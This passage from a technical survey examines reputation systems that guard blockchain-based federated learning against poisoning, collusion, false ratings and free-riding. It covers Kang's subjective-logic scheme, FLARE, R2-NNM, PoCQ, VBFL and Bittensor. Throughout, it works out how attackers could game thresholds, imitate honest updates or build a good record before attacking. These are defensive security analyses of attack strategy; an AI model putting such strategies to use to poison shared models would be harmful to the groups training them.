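Suppose the worker's first six interactions were good and took place more than three days ago, while one good interaction and all three bad ones are recent. Then $\alpha$ becomes 6 × 0.16 + 0.24 = 1.20 and $\beta$ becomes 3 × 0.36 = 1.08. The reputation falls from 0.68 to 0.52.

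This worker can raise its reputation to 0.60 by doing nothing for three days. All ten interactions then count as older and carry the same recency weight, which cancels out because the reputation depends only on the ratio of good to bad. Dividing events into recent and older ones therefore punishes a worker that has just turned bad only until its bad events also count as older.

### Opinions from other publishers

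The publisher downloads the other publishers' opinions of the worker and averages them, with more weight for publishers that know the worker well. Familiarity is the number of times a publisher has dealt with this worker, divided by its average number of dealings with each worker, using the same event weights as before. The publisher then merges the average with its own opinion:

$$b_{\text{final}} = \frac{b_{\text{own}}\,u_{\text{rec}} + b_{\text{rec}}\,u_{\text{own}}}{u_{\text{own}} + u_{\text{rec}} - u_{\text{own}}u_{\text{rec}}}$$

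Here "rec" marks the averaged recommendation. Distrust follows the same formula, and the final uncertainty is $u_{\text{own}}u_{\text{rec}}$ divided by the same denominator. The formula multiplies each belief by the other opinion's uncertainty, so the more certain opinion counts for more.

A lying publisher can therefore increase its influence in two ways: by claiming to be certain, and by dealing with its accomplice often enough to count as familiar. Suppose publisher A rates the worker 0.52 from its own experience. B and C are honest, and each reports belief of 0.4, distrust of 0.4 and uncertainty of 0.2. D is the worker's accomplice and reports complete belief with no uncertainty.

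| Recommendations | Final reputation |
|---|---|
| B and C | 0.52 |
| B, C and D, equally familiar | 0.59 |
| B, C and D, with D three times as familiar | 0.69 |

If A's threshold is 0.6, A hires the worker in the last case. Kang and colleagues keep the publisher's own opinion in the formula to protect against collusion by the others. But if every recommendation comes from liars who claim zero uncertainty, $u_{\text{rec}}$ is zero and A's own opinion drops out of the formula. A minimum for reported uncertainty would prevent this.

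False complaints enter in the same way and can carry more weight, because the familiarity measure counts bad interactions 1.5 times as much as good ones. A publisher that reports bad experiences can therefore get up to 1.5 times the weight of one that reports the same number of good ones.

Related designs by Kang and others weight recommenders differently. According to Cai and colleagues, a publisher in these designs gives more weight to recommenders whose opinions resemble its own, as measured by adjusted cosine similarity. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of ratings, treated as arrows, point in the same direction. The adjusted version usually subtracts each rater's average first, so a generous rater and a strict one can still agree.

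Comparing publishers' ratings for similarity exposes a publisher that lies about every worker, but misses one that lies about a single worker. Suppose publisher A has rated five workers 0.8 and five others 0.4. Publisher D copies nine of these ratings from the public ledger and raises its accomplice's rating from 0.4 to 0.9. The cosine similarity between the two sets of ratings is 0.97. Subtracting each publisher's average rating first lowers it to 0.73, which is still high enough for D's recommendation to count. Weighting by similarity also gives a publisher with unusual but accurate experience of a worker little influence on the others.

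### The 2018 and 2019 simulations

In 2018, Kang and colleagues tested a reputation scheme against false praise, using the recorded movements of 200 San Francisco taxis and 400 simulated roadside units. One unit behaved well for five minutes, then mistreated 50 honest vehicles while 10 accomplices kept praising it. Its reputation still fell sharply. In a separate one-hour test with ten malicious units and a threshold of 0.5, the scheme detected all ten. However, honest complainants outnumbered accomplices five to one in the first test, and the paper assumes that attackers control only a small share of the vehicles. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the scheme would handle a worker whom only a few publishers know.

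The 2019 simulation used ten workers and images of handwritten digits. Two workers attacked by training on deliberately mislabelled images, four had images of only some of the digits, and four had good data. When 90% of the attackers' labels were changed and the data was very uneven among the workers with only some of the digits, accuracy was 76.1%, 7.7% lower than with one attacker.

To test the ratings, Kang and colleagues had a worker behave well for six tasks and then train on bad data 80% of the time for 30 publishers. The worker's reputation fell faster at first under the weighted scheme than under subjective logic without the weights. A third method, which subtracts bad events from good ones and divides by their total, overtook the weighted scheme after 12 rounds. Kang and colleagues argue that this method reacts too strongly to recent events and penalises honest workers for accidental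 mistakes.

They also found that stricter thresholds gave more accurate models, and that above 0.45 all three formulas gave equally accurate ones. The attack was easy to detect, since the attackers had changed nine labels in ten. The scheme also treats the four honest workers with incomplete data as unreliable.

### How later ledger systems changed the scheme

In the 2019 design, each publisher calculates reputations itself. In *Reliable Distributed Computing for Metaverse* (2021), the computers that run the blockchain combine the recorded opinions instead. Some other systems calculate reputations with a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. Both alternatives prevent a publisher from miscalculating a score unnoticed.

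*Towards a Secure and Reliable Federated Learning using Blockchain* (2022) divides the devices into groups called shards and weights their opinions, partly by a function of time, as they pass to the main chain. Cai and colleagues describe a system by Gao and co-workers in which evidence gradually loses weight and a worker's pay depends on its reputation multiplied by its contribution. In another system, by Qi and co-workers, several servers test each update on their own data and then combine their results, so the score depends less on one server's test set.

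Cai and colleagues compared 16 blockchain systems in 2024. Eleven used reputation to choose participants, seven to set rewards or penalties, and four to decide how much weight to give each update. Only two used participants' ratings of one another.

In *Blockchain Assisted Trust Management for Data-Parallel Distributed Learning*, Song, He and colleagues (2025) use nodes' trust values as stakes in deciding what goes on the blockchain. These values depend partly on the quality of a node's model and partly on other nodes' evaluations. An attacker that has earned trust could therefore gain influence over the blockchain as well as the model, which gives attackers more reason to behave well at first and turn hostile later.

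### How much damage a good record allows

All these designs assume that past conduct predicts future conduct. Kang and colleagues expect well-rated workers to stay honest because they earn more that way. That is reasonable for workers who care only about pay. But a competitor that wants to spoil the model may be willing to work honestly for a few months to earn a good rating first, and so may a worker about to leave the network.

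Under these event weights, a good record lets a worker attack for more rounds before its rating falls too low for it to be hired. Suppose a publisher hires only workers rated above 0.5, relies only on its own records and recognises every attack. A worker with six recent good rounds falls below 0.5 at its fifth bad round. A worker with 30 good rounds falls below 0.5 at its 14th bad round if the good rounds are older, and at its 21st if they are recent.

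An attacker can also mix good and bad rounds indefinitely. If it poisons three rounds in ten, spread evenly, its reputation settles at 0.60, and even at four in ten it stays at 0.5. But in this scheme a good reputation only gets a worker hired. The publisher still checks every update and discards those it recognises as harmful, so the main danger comes from attacks that pass the check and earn the worker another good mark.

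### FLARE and the attacker that imitates honest updates

Younesi and colleagues designed FLARE, the server-based system from 2025 mentioned earlier, to catch attackers that change their behaviour. It scores each party on three things:

- **Consistency:** how closely the party's update points in the same direction as its own past updates.
- **Normality:** how far the update lies from the average of that round, allowing for the normal spread of each parameter.
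- **Reliability:** how regularly the party takes part and how steady its response times are.

FLARE combines the three scores with weights that change during training. For example, consistency counts for more once the model has settled. Parties that score above a threshold take part fully, and those that score between half the threshold and the threshold have less influence. FLARE excludes those below half the threshold.

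The threshold starts at 0.5. It rises as the model settles and falls when many parties look suspicious, so that the system does not exclude too many at once. A colluding group could exploit this by having some members attack openly. If three of the ten parties in a round do so, the threshold drops by 0.15, which makes it easier for their accomplices to pass.

In FLARE, a good round adds 0.05 to a party's reputation and a bad one subtracts 0.15, so reputation stays level on average if one round in four is bad. An attacker that is hostile in 30% of rounds should lose an average of 0.01 per round. But if FLARE misses a fifth of the attacks, only 24% of the attacker's rounds count as bad and its reputation rises slightly. The published pseudocode is more lenient, because it counts a round as good whenever the score is at least half the threshold, so a party that FLARE classes as suspicious can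 still gain reputation.

Younesi and colleagues tested FLARE with 100 parties, ten of which trained in each of 200 rounds, on non-IID data. One attacker alternated between honest and hostile rounds. Another, their own "statistical mimicry" attacker, sent updates close to its honest ones but with a small, steady push in a harmful direction. ALIE, an older attack, uses colluding parties that estimate the range of honest updates and stay within it. The table gives the detection score F1, which is 1 if the system finds every attacker and flags nobody else.

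| Attacker | Digits | Colour photographs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Statistical mimicry | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| ALIE | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

FLARE coped well with the attacker that switched between good and bad behaviour, but ALIE defeated it on the two harder tasks. Using three scores instead of one adds little protection against ALIE, because its attackers can easily pass two of them. A party that pushes in the same harmful direction from the start is consistent with its own past, and it can easily turn up on time. ALIE is designed to pass the third score, normality, by imitating honest updates. Honest updates probably also vary more on the harder tasks, which would let ALIE's updates do more harm without standing out.

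The paper reports almost the same numbers for mimicry and ALIE twice, the second time as percentages for the trained model's accuracy. At least one set is probably mislabelled, so the exact values are uncertain. On the photographs, ALIE also raised the model's loss, a measure of its average error, from 1.49 without an attack to 3.85.

Younesi and colleagues also removed parts of FLARE one at a time. Without the gradual loss and recovery of reputation, accuracy fell by an average of 4.5 percentage points. It fell by 8.4 points when the system accepted or excluded participants outright instead of reducing the influence of those with uncertain scores. Carrying reputation forward therefore helped, but the way the system handled uncertain scores mattered more.

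### Backdoors that leave reputations intact

In August 2026, Bouchiha and Blanc studied crowdsourced training in which publishers hire workers, much as in Kang's design. They used 20 workers, six of them malicious, and images of clothing, traffic signs and common objects. The six planted backdoors only between rounds 60 and 80 and otherwise behaved normally.

The blockchain design AutoDFL ranks updates by how much they improve accuracy and reduce loss on test data, so it is poorly suited to detecting backdoors. In some tests, the backdoor worked almost every time. The table shows results for one of the backdoor attacks on non-IID images of clothing.

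| Scheme | Attackers detected | Honest workers rejected | Honest reputation | Attackers' reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDFL | 49% | 29% | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| DeepSight | 0% | 0% | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Multi-Krum | 96% | 26% | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| R2-NNM | 96% | 26% | 0.82 | 0.10 |

DeepSight groups similar updates to find attackers. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that keeps several updates instead of one. Bouchiha and Blanc's own method, R2-NNM, mixes each update with its nearest neighbours, giving more weight to those with good reputations, and then applies Multi-Krum.

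The figure of about 0.85 given earlier for AutoDFL comes from the paper's text, but the final averages in its results for non-IID data are only 0.39 to 0.42 across the three image collections. The higher figure may be for an individual worker or an earlier round. Even these averages are more than four times what attackers had under Multi-Krum.

Bouchiha and Blanc simulated these reputations rather than taking them directly from the training runs. They measured how often each defence caught attackers and rejected honest workers, then drew a random verdict for every worker in every round at those rates. A worker's long-run reputation therefore roughly matches the share of rounds in which the defence accepts it. Attackers caught half the time end up near 0.5, however long the system's memory is. The simulation shows how detection errors affect reputation, but it leaves out the change of behaviour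 at round 60, so it cannot show how long an earned reputation protects an attacker.

Adding reputation to the filter made almost no difference to detection. The same neighbour-mixing method without reputation also caught 96% of attackers and rejected 26% of honest workers. With 100 workers instead of 20, detection fell to about 85% for both versions.

The high rejection rate for honest workers is at least partly due to Multi-Krum keeping only 13 of the 20 updates in every round. If all six attackers are active, it has to reject at least one of the 14 honest workers, or 7%, which is the rate Bouchiha and Blanc report when the attack starts in the first round. When it starts at round 60, the rate is 26%. They attribute the increase to attackers blending in with honest workers, but Multi-Krum also rejects seven workers in each of the first 60 rounds, when nobody is attacking.

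### How long should a reputation last?

Many systems update a reputation by mixing the old value with the latest verdict $x$, which is 1 for a good round and 0 for a bad one:

$$R_{\text{new}} = m R_{\text{old}} + (1-m)\,x$$

The memory parameter $m$ sets how much the past counts. If it is high, a trusted worker can attack for many rounds before its reputation runs out, but if it is low, one or two wrong verdicts can ruin an honest worker's reputation. The table compares two workers. The first starts with a reputation of 1 and attacks in every round, and the system detects every attack. The second is honest and has a reputation of 0.75, the average for a worker the system wrongly rejects a quarter of the time.

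| Memory $m$ | Attacks before reputation is below 0.5 | Wrong verdicts in a row before an honest worker is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 8 |

With a one-in-four error rate, both verdicts in a given pair are wrong about 6% of the time, so at $m = 0.8$ an honest worker's rating will regularly drop below 0.5. Eight wrong verdicts in a row are extremely unlikely if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent for a worker with unusual data, so a long memory protects that worker only for a while.

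Bouchiha and Blanc chose 0.95 to favour long-term consistency, but their formula lowers the value during a warm-up period. With the settings they found best, it reaches 0.475 by round 25. If it stays there, the ratings depend on little more than the last few rounds.

FLARE makes reputation fall faster than it rises, so earlier ratings lose weight quickly only when a party behaves badly. This works if the system rarely flags honest parties by mistake. If it wrongly flagged an honest party in 26% of rounds, the rate given above for Multi-Krum and R2-NNM, that party would slowly lose its whole reputation under FLARE's rule. To treat honest parties fairly, FLARE would need a more accurate check than either of those methods.

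Bouchiha and Blanc's second score, which carries over from task to task, also falls faster than it rises, but it gives the past more weight as a worker completes more tasks. In an example with made-up settings, two workers each have a reputation of 0.8 and score 0.1 on their next task. The one that has completed two tasks drops to 0.18, while the one that has completed 20 drops only to 0.50. This is fair to a reliable worker that does badly on one task, but it also gives an attacker a reason to complete 20 tasks honestly before attacking.

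## Ratings that others can recompute: PoCQ

In most of the designs so far, a party can give a false rating with little risk, because it relies on its own test data, model or records and nobody else can repeat the check. In *PoCQ* ("proof of contribution quality"), Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) try to let others check the ratings in groups that train without a server. Small committees judge each update, and every committee member publishes its vote and the numbers it is based on. If a vote contradicts those numbers, the group can expel the voter.

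### Committees with private evidence

Committees are an older idea. In *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020), each committee member tests new updates on its own data and reports the accuracy as a score. Each update's final score is the median of the members' scores, and the parties with the best scores can form the next committee. Li and colleagues argue that an honest majority on the first committee keeps attackers off all later ones, because joining requires good scores from the current members.

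The PoCQ paper also considers attackers who behave well until they hold half the committee seats. Its calculations show that, with 1,000 active parties, attackers are likely to reach half the seats only when they make up about half the parties. That holds for large committees but not small ones. If 40% of the parties are attackers, a random committee of 100 has an attacking majority about 1% of the time, compared with about 32% for a committee of five.

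In a simulation with 900 devices and handwritten characters, colluding committee members gave one another's noisy updates scores of 90 to 100%. The system still withstood a larger share of attackers than plain averaging or the median did. But it could not expose the false scores, because a member who reports 95% for a useless model can always say that the model did well on that member's own data.

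*Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (Chen, Asif and colleagues, 2021) proposes a system called VBFL that has the same weakness. In each round of its tests, 20 devices split into 12 workers that train, five validators that vote and three miners that record the results. A validator trains the shared model on its own data for one pass and compares the result with the worker's model. If the worker's model is more than eight percentage points less accurate, the validator votes against it. Chen and colleagues found the eight-point threshold by examining simulation logs in which they knew which devices were attackers. They acknowledge that real validators would not have this information.

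With three attackers adding strong random noise, VBFL reached 87% accuracy on handwritten digits, against about 12% for ordinary federated averaging. It did almost as well when the attackers also reversed their votes as validators. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because if roles are random, three attackers among 20 devices hold a majority of the five validator seats in fewer than 1% of rounds. All the validators also used the same test images, so the honest ones had little reason to disagree.

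VBFL gives validators no incentive to vote correctly either. A validator earns one point for each signature it verifies and one for each vote, whether or not the vote is correct, so with 12 workers it earns 24 points. A worker that trains on 3,000 images for five passes earns 15,000 points if the vote is in its favour. The worker calculates this reward itself, from figures that others cannot check. These points determine which miner's record the group accepts.

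LBFL, a lighter system from 2024, has committee members briefly retrain each update on a smaller private dataset, and their votes are just as hard to check.

### A round of PoCQ

PoCQ does without test data. Its validators compare each update with other updates from the same round:

1. Each party trains the current model and posts a signed hash of its update, along with the update's size in each layer of the network.
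2. The hash of the previous block assigns a small committee to each party. Everyone can work out who judges whom, and nobody can choose their own judges.
3. The party sends the full update to its committee, whose members check it against the hash.
4. Each validator compares the update's size and direction with those of the other updates it holds.
5. The validator publishes a signed vote and the values it used.
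6. The group accepts or rejects the update by a vote weighted by reputation.

Because the hash comes first, a party cannot alter its update after seeing the others, or send different versions to different validators.

The size of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared values, so the update (3, 4) has size 5. For each layer, the validator compares an update's size with the median size of the other updates and rejects the update if it is far larger. The validator also uses a lower limit to catch updates that are too small to come from real training. It compares the directions of updates using cosine similarity.

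The size and direction checks catch different attacks. Adding random noise to every parameter increases an update's size, and in the experiments with noise the size check raised 5.28 flags per round and the direction check none. In a sign-flipping attack, the attacker reverses its update, for example turning (3, 4) into (−3, −4). This changes the update's direction but leaves its size at 5. Under this attack, the size check raised 0.36 flags per round and the direction check 6.20.

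Comparing updates also takes little time. Validation took each PoCQ validator 125 milliseconds per round, against 253 for LBFL and 1,530 for VBFL, both of which involve retraining. PoCQ has more signatures to verify, though, and with those included it took 296 milliseconds, against 308 for LBFL. Training took about 3.6 seconds, so PoCQ made a round about 8% longer.

### Which votes others can check

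Anyone who can read the blockchain can repeat the size test, because the sizes are public and the committee assignments show whose sizes a validator should have used. Suppose the other updates a validator holds have sizes of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5 in one layer, and the rule allows up to four times the median, which is 8.8. An update of size 2.3 passes. If the validator rejects it for its size, anyone can use the public sizes to show that the signed rejection is wrong.

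An outsider cannot repeat the direction test from the blockchain alone, because the test needs every value in the updates and the blockchain holds only their hashes and sizes. Storing full updates there would take up far more space and let everyone search them for traces of private data. A worker whose update the committee has rejected can challenge the vote, and the hashes then prevent either side from substituting a different update for the one it committed to.

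Only a rejected worker can bring a challenge, so challenges help honest workers fight false rejections but do nothing about false praise. If an attacker sends a reversed update and its accomplices vote for it, the attacker has no reason to challenge the result. Suppose eight of 20 parties collude, and each committee has five members with equal reputations. The colluders would hold a majority on the committee judging a colluder's update about 24% of the time, and a majority is enough to get a reversed update into the model.

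*LiteChain* (2025) describes a system in which any device can dispute a rating. A dispute temporarily freezes the reputation, and a randomly selected organisation settles the dispute from the records. A bystander could use this to report false praise, but a competitor could also file disputes to keep an honest party's reputation frozen.

### How votes change a reputation

A PoCQ validator votes $v_j = 1$ for a valid update and $v_j = -1$ for an invalid one. If $R_j$ is the validator's reputation, the update's score is

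$$S = \frac{\sum_j R_j v_j}{\sum_j R_j}$$

and the group accepts the update if $S$ is above zero. Suppose two validators with reputations of 0.9 and 0.8 vote for an update, and three newcomers with reputations of 0.5 vote against it. The score is (1.7 − 1.5)/3.2 = 0.06, so the update goes through although most of the committee opposed it.

PoCQ then averages the accepted updates, weighting each in proportion to its worker's reputation. The weights don't depend on data size, so a worker gains nothing by exaggerating how much data it has.

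The score also changes the worker's own reputation:

$$R_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,R_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,S$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. PoCQ suspends a party whose reputation drops below 0.1. The table follows two parties whose updates every validator rejects, counting only the votes on their updates.

| Rejections in a row | Newcomer | Party with a perfect record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
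| 1 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.215 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.0935 (suspended) | 0.46 |
| 4 | | 0.31 |
| 5 | | 0.18 |
| 6 | | 0.06 (suspended) |

A perfect record therefore gives an attacker three more rounds. An attacker that spreads out its attacks can stay much longer. If the committee unanimously rejects three in every ten of the attacker's updates and accepts the rest, the attacker's reputation settles at around 0.4. The rejected updates do no harm, but the attacker keeps its vote on other parties' work.

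A split vote can lower a worker's reputation even when the group accepts its update. In the example with the three newcomers, a worker with a reputation of 0.8 would drop to 0.73. If a quarter of the voting weight always opposes a worker, its score is 0.5 every time and its reputation drifts towards 0.5, however good its work is. This could happen to a hospital with unusual patients even if no one lies.

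PoCQ's penalties depend on the strength of the evidence. A party that has provably cheated, for example by signing a vote that contradicts its own numbers, loses its place permanently. A party with a low reputation is only suspended temporarily, because honest parties with unusual data can also produce strange updates. Permanent removal applies only to an identity, so a cheat who can whitewash its record by rejoining under a new one comes back with a reputation of 0.5.

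An earlier version of *PoCQ* was harsher. It permanently excluded any party whose reputation fell below 0.1 after the first few rounds. It also penalised validators who disagreed with the committee's decision, so if three colluders on a committee of five rejected an honest update, it could penalise the two honest validators. Checking votes against published numbers means that penalties no longer depend on the majority, at least for the size test.

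### Five attacks on tissue images

Abed and colleagues tested the current version on PathMNIST, a collection of colon tissue images in nine classes. Four of the 20 parties were attackers. The tests covered random noise, sign-flipping and three attacks known as Fang, Min-Max and LIE, in which the attackers use what they know about honest updates to keep their own within the normal range. LIE, under the name ALIE, also defeated FLARE on its harder tasks.

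The table shows the percentage of updates that each system rejected when the parties' data were non-IID.

| Attack | PoCQ | VBFL | LBFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 93 | 51 | 92 |
| Sign-flipping | 91 | 69 | 92 |
| Fang | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-Max | 5 | 25 | 96 |
| LIE | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Honest updates, average over the attacks | 1 | 8 | 77 |

LBFL appears to catch the most hostile updates, but it also rejects three quarters of the honest ones. Under the Fang attack, it accepted every hostile update and rejected 76% of the honest ones, which is worse than choosing at random. PoCQ wrongly flagged very few honest updates, but it missed nearly every update from attackers who tried to make theirs look honest.

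The record on exclusions is similar. Over the five attacks together, each system faced 20 attackers and 80 honest parties.

| System | Attackers excluded | Honest parties excluded | Exclusions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 8 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 67% |
| VBFL | 12 of 20 | 25 of 80 | 32% |
| LBFL | 12 of 20 | 42 of 80 | 22% |

PoCQ's eight were probably the four noisy attackers and the four sign-flippers. All its exclusions in these runs were temporary, and the last came by round 18. Abed and colleagues argue that missing an attacker does less harm than losing an honest hospital, because PoCQ tests the attacker's updates again in every round, while losing the hospital means losing its data. This is convincing for attackers whose updates the tests can recognise, but further rounds of the same tests would not have helped under LIE.

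In nine sets of runs on three image collections, the earlier version excluded all 36 attackers and only nine honest parties, while the current version excluded 8 of 20 attackers. Both versions describe much the same kind of defence, so the fall mostly reflects better testing. Every attacker in the earlier tests used random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The current version's main noise test uses 0.004, and its other four attacks are new.

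The size test misses most hostile updates when the noise in them is small. PoCQ rejected 13% of hostile updates at a noise level of 0.002 and 93% at 0.004. Abed and colleagues see little danger in the smaller noise, because at 0.002 the model was 76.3% accurate with PoCQ and 74.3% with no defence. But random noise is a weak test of this argument because it largely cancels out over many parties and rounds. Small pushes in the same direction every round add up, as Karimireddy and colleagues showed for rules without a memory.

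The comparison may also be unfair to VBFL. With IID data, VBFL caught none of the noisy updates. Abed and colleagues say this is because validators retrain each update on their own data before measuring it, which repairs the damage. Chen and colleagues describe VBFL that way in their introduction, but in their detailed algorithm the validator retrains only its own copy of the shared model and tests the worker's model as it arrived. Retraining could not hide the noise in that case, so the original algorithm might have done better.

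### False votes and copied work

PoCQ did best against bad-mouthing. Abed and colleagues had three, six and then nine of the 20 parties vote against honest workers. Each time, PoCQ removed all the false voters and no honest parties. With nine false voters, the model reached 75.8% accuracy, compared with 77.6% when nobody attacked.

In PoCQ, each false vote is evidence against the voter, however many others voted the same way. Counting votes could not have achieved the same result. With nine false voters and committees of five, an honest worker would face a majority of false voters about 44% of the time if everyone had the same reputation.

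However, the proof comes from the size part of the vote. A more careful lying validator would accept the public sizes and object to the direction. Whether PoCQ caught the lie would then depend on the rejected worker bringing a challenge. The reported attacks on the voting also leave out validators who vote for an accomplice's harmful update, in which case no one brings a challenge.

The results for free-riders depend on whether they try to hide. In each test, four parties either sent an old update again or copied another party's.

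| What the free-riders sent | Removed or suspended | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An old update, unchanged | 4 of 4 | 77.2% |
| Another party's update, unchanged | 4 of 4 | 77.7% |
| An old update, slightly altered | 2 of 4 | 74.9% |
| Another party's update, slightly altered | 0 of 4 | 77.2% |

An exact copy of an update has the same hash as the original, so a search of the blockchain finds it, but the slightest change produces a different hash. Some altered copies of old updates were too small to pass as real training. An altered copy of a current update, however, has a normal size and direction, so it looks like honest work. To make one, a copier would presumably need to see the original before posting its own hash, perhaps with help from an accomplice.

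Abed and colleagues point out that the altered copies did no measurable harm to the model. But PoCQ's reputation scores are supposed to reflect contribution, and copying could earn a party that contributed nothing as high a score as the party it copied. If the group paid its members by reputation, the copier would collect a full share.

### When attackers reach half the group

To test how many attackers PoCQ could withstand, Abed and colleagues raised the number from four to 11 out of 20. With random noise attacks, accuracy fell only from 77.2% to 73.1%, because each attacker's noise is different and each oversized update still stands out on its own.

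Under sign-flipping, however, PoCQ failed when the number of attackers rose from eight to ten. Its accuracy fell from 77.6% to 13.2%, and the share of honest updates it rejected rose from 11% to 96%. VBFL and LBFL failed at the same point, with accuracies of 18.6% and 4.7%.

The sign-flippers' updates all point in roughly the same reversed direction. Once they make up most of the updates a validator holds, the validator treats that direction as normal and the honest updates as the attack. The group will then expel honest parties, even if every validator is honest and every calculation is correct. When sign-flippers supply less than half of the updates, PoCQ has some extra protection because it leaves parties it has just rejected out of the next round's comparisons.

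A larger committee did not change this limit. A larger sample reflects the makeup of the whole group more accurately, which helps only if most of the group is honest. Suppose there are 20 parties, and a validator compares an honest party's update with a random selection of the others. If eight of the 20 are attackers, the chance that they form a majority of the selection falls from about 34% with five updates to about 25% with nine. If 11 are attackers, the chance rises from 66% to 75%.

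The limit applies to the parties still active, so excluding some parties can raise the attackers' share. In one test with 20 parties, six gave false votes while four others used the Fang attack. PoCQ removed all six false voters, but it also suspended four honest parties and missed the Fang attackers, who then made up four of the ten remaining parties. Accuracy fell to 67.7%, the worst result in the tests of false voting and free-riding.

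This suggests a strategy for a coalition that can spare some members. Some lie openly and get expelled, while the others send subtle updates and wait for the group to shrink. The strategy works only if honest parties leave too, because expelling the liars alone returns the attackers' share to what it would have been had the liars never joined.

### Correct calculations and wrong verdicts

Recomputing a PoCQ vote shows whether the validator applied the rule correctly, but not whether the rule was right to reject the update. An honest validator has to vote against a specialist hospital whose updates point away from everyone else's, and anyone who recomputes that vote from the published numbers will get the same result. In the earlier version, Abed and colleagues found that PoCQ wrongly excluded a few honest parties when the data was extremely uneven, and they mention hospitals with rare patient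 groups as an example.

A test of accuracy comes closer to what the group wants to know. Zhang, Hua and Qian (2023), in *Secure Decentralized Learning with Blockchain*, make such a test repeatable by having auditors test every model on the same validation set, which they assemble from samples that the parties contribute under differential privacy. A smart contract ignores results far from the majority's and averages the rest. Auditors who often submit such outliers lose a deposit. Although any auditor could repeat the test, the scheme still uses agreement to decide who lied, and it assumes that fewer than a third of the auditors are dishonest.

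A party's reputation in this scheme also starts at 0.5. It halves when the accuracy of the party's model is more than two standard deviations below the recent average, and rises by only 0.02 when the accuracy is two standard deviations above it. In a simulation with 100 parties, 30% of them malicious, digit recognition lost 0.73% in accuracy with reputations and 10.28% without them. On small colour photographs, the losses were 2.49% with reputations and 19.20% without. But halving is slow to remove an occasional attacker. A party that attacked only in rounds 4, 10, 50, 80 and 90 stayed in the group until after round 95.

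The auditors refuse a dataset contributed to the shared test data if the starting model does much worse on it than on the data they already have. This keeps out junk, but it may also keep out the rare cases that would have shown the specialist hospital's value.

Newer systems let others verify more kinds of calculation. *DICE* (2026) describes validators who commit to their results before anyone reveals them, while a sample of validators checks parts of the work. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A party proves that its model reaches a stated average error on data it has committed to. It cannot misstate that error, but it might still choose easy or invented data.

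*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses cryptographic proofs for the averaging, so anyone can verify that the final model came from applying the published rule to every submitted update. The public commitments reveal nothing about the updates, whereas PoCQ's validators have to see the updates they judge, so a curious committee member can study them. A similar proof could in principle verify the result of PoCQ's direction test and make challenges unnecessary, but it would not make the test itself more accurate.

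It is also hard to say how well PoCQ would work in other settings, because the current tests use only one collection of small images and 20 parties. Normal sizes and directions will vary with the task and the model, and Abed and colleagues wrote that a group would have to tune the earlier version's thresholds before using it. They tested that version on more datasets, but only against strong noise, which is the easiest to detect.

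Also, the limit of half the group applies to identities, not parties, so in an open network one sign-flipper could outnumber 20 honest parties by registering 20 extra keys.

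## Ratings that pay money in an open network: Bittensor

Bittensor, a public blockchain network for AI work, weights each vote by its stake, the tokens locked up behind it. Someone with 40 tokens therefore gains no influence by splitting them among forty identities. The drawback is that richer participants have more say over the ratings.

The network regularly creates new units of its token, TAO, and distributes them according to the scores that some participants give others. The sums are large enough to attract cheats. In spring 2025, all TAO in circulation was worth about $2.1 billion, according to *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025).

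### Who scores whom

Bittensor consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of work, such as answering prompts, storing files or training a model. The creator of a subnet sets the task and the rules for judging the work. Miners do the work, and validators test it and score each miner. Miners don't rate anyone, so the evaluation is not fully mutual, but validators affect one another's pay because the blockchain compares their scores.

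In July 2025, Bittensor let only the 64 validators with the most stake in a subnet score its miners, and each needed a stake weight of at least 1,000. Part of that stake can come from delegators, who lock their tokens behind a validator and share its earnings after it takes a commission.

The blockchain turns the scores into payments once per epoch, which lasts about 72 minutes. In early 2025, the subnet's owner received 18% of the payments, and miners and validators, as groups, received 41% each.

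### Cutting down high scores

The rule that combines the scores is Yuma Consensus. Each validator $i$ has a share $S_i$ of the stake and divides a total score of 1 among the miners, giving $W_{ij}$ to miner $j$. As Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains, the blockchain then finds the highest score for each miner that has the backing of at least half the stake:

$$\overline{W}_j = \max\Big\{w : \sum_{i:\,W_{ij} \ge w} S_i \ge 0.5\Big\}$$

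It cuts any higher score down to this level and leaves lower scores alone. The miner's rank is the stake-weighted sum of what remains,

$$R_j = \sum_i S_i \min(W_{ij}, \overline{W}_j)$$

and its pay is proportional to its rank.

In a made-up subnet with three validators and two miners, miner P does most of the useful work and miner Q is an ally of validator C.

| Validator | Stake | Score for P | Score for Q | Score for Q after the cut |
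|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 35% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 25% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Only a quarter of the stake backs a score of 0.9 for Q, so the blockchain cuts C's score to 0.1. Q's rank is 0.10 and P's is 0.70, which gives Q 12.5% of the miners' pay. Q would get 30% without the cut, and 10% if C had scored honestly. The remaining gain comes from C's low score for P, which the rule doesn't raise.

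### Paying validators for agreement

A validator earns money through bonds, which are claims on the success of the miners it supports. Its bond with a miner is the share of that miner's rank that it contributed. If miner P has a rank of 0.70 and validator A contributed 0.36 of that, A holds 51% of the bonds with P. The validators' half of the payments is divided in line with the miners' half, so A's bond is worth more when P does better.

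With the default penalty, and scores that stay the same over time, the miners' ranks cancel out of this calculation. What is left is a simple formula for validator $i$'s share of the validators' pay:

$$D_i = \frac{S_i T_i}{\sum_k S_k T_k}$$

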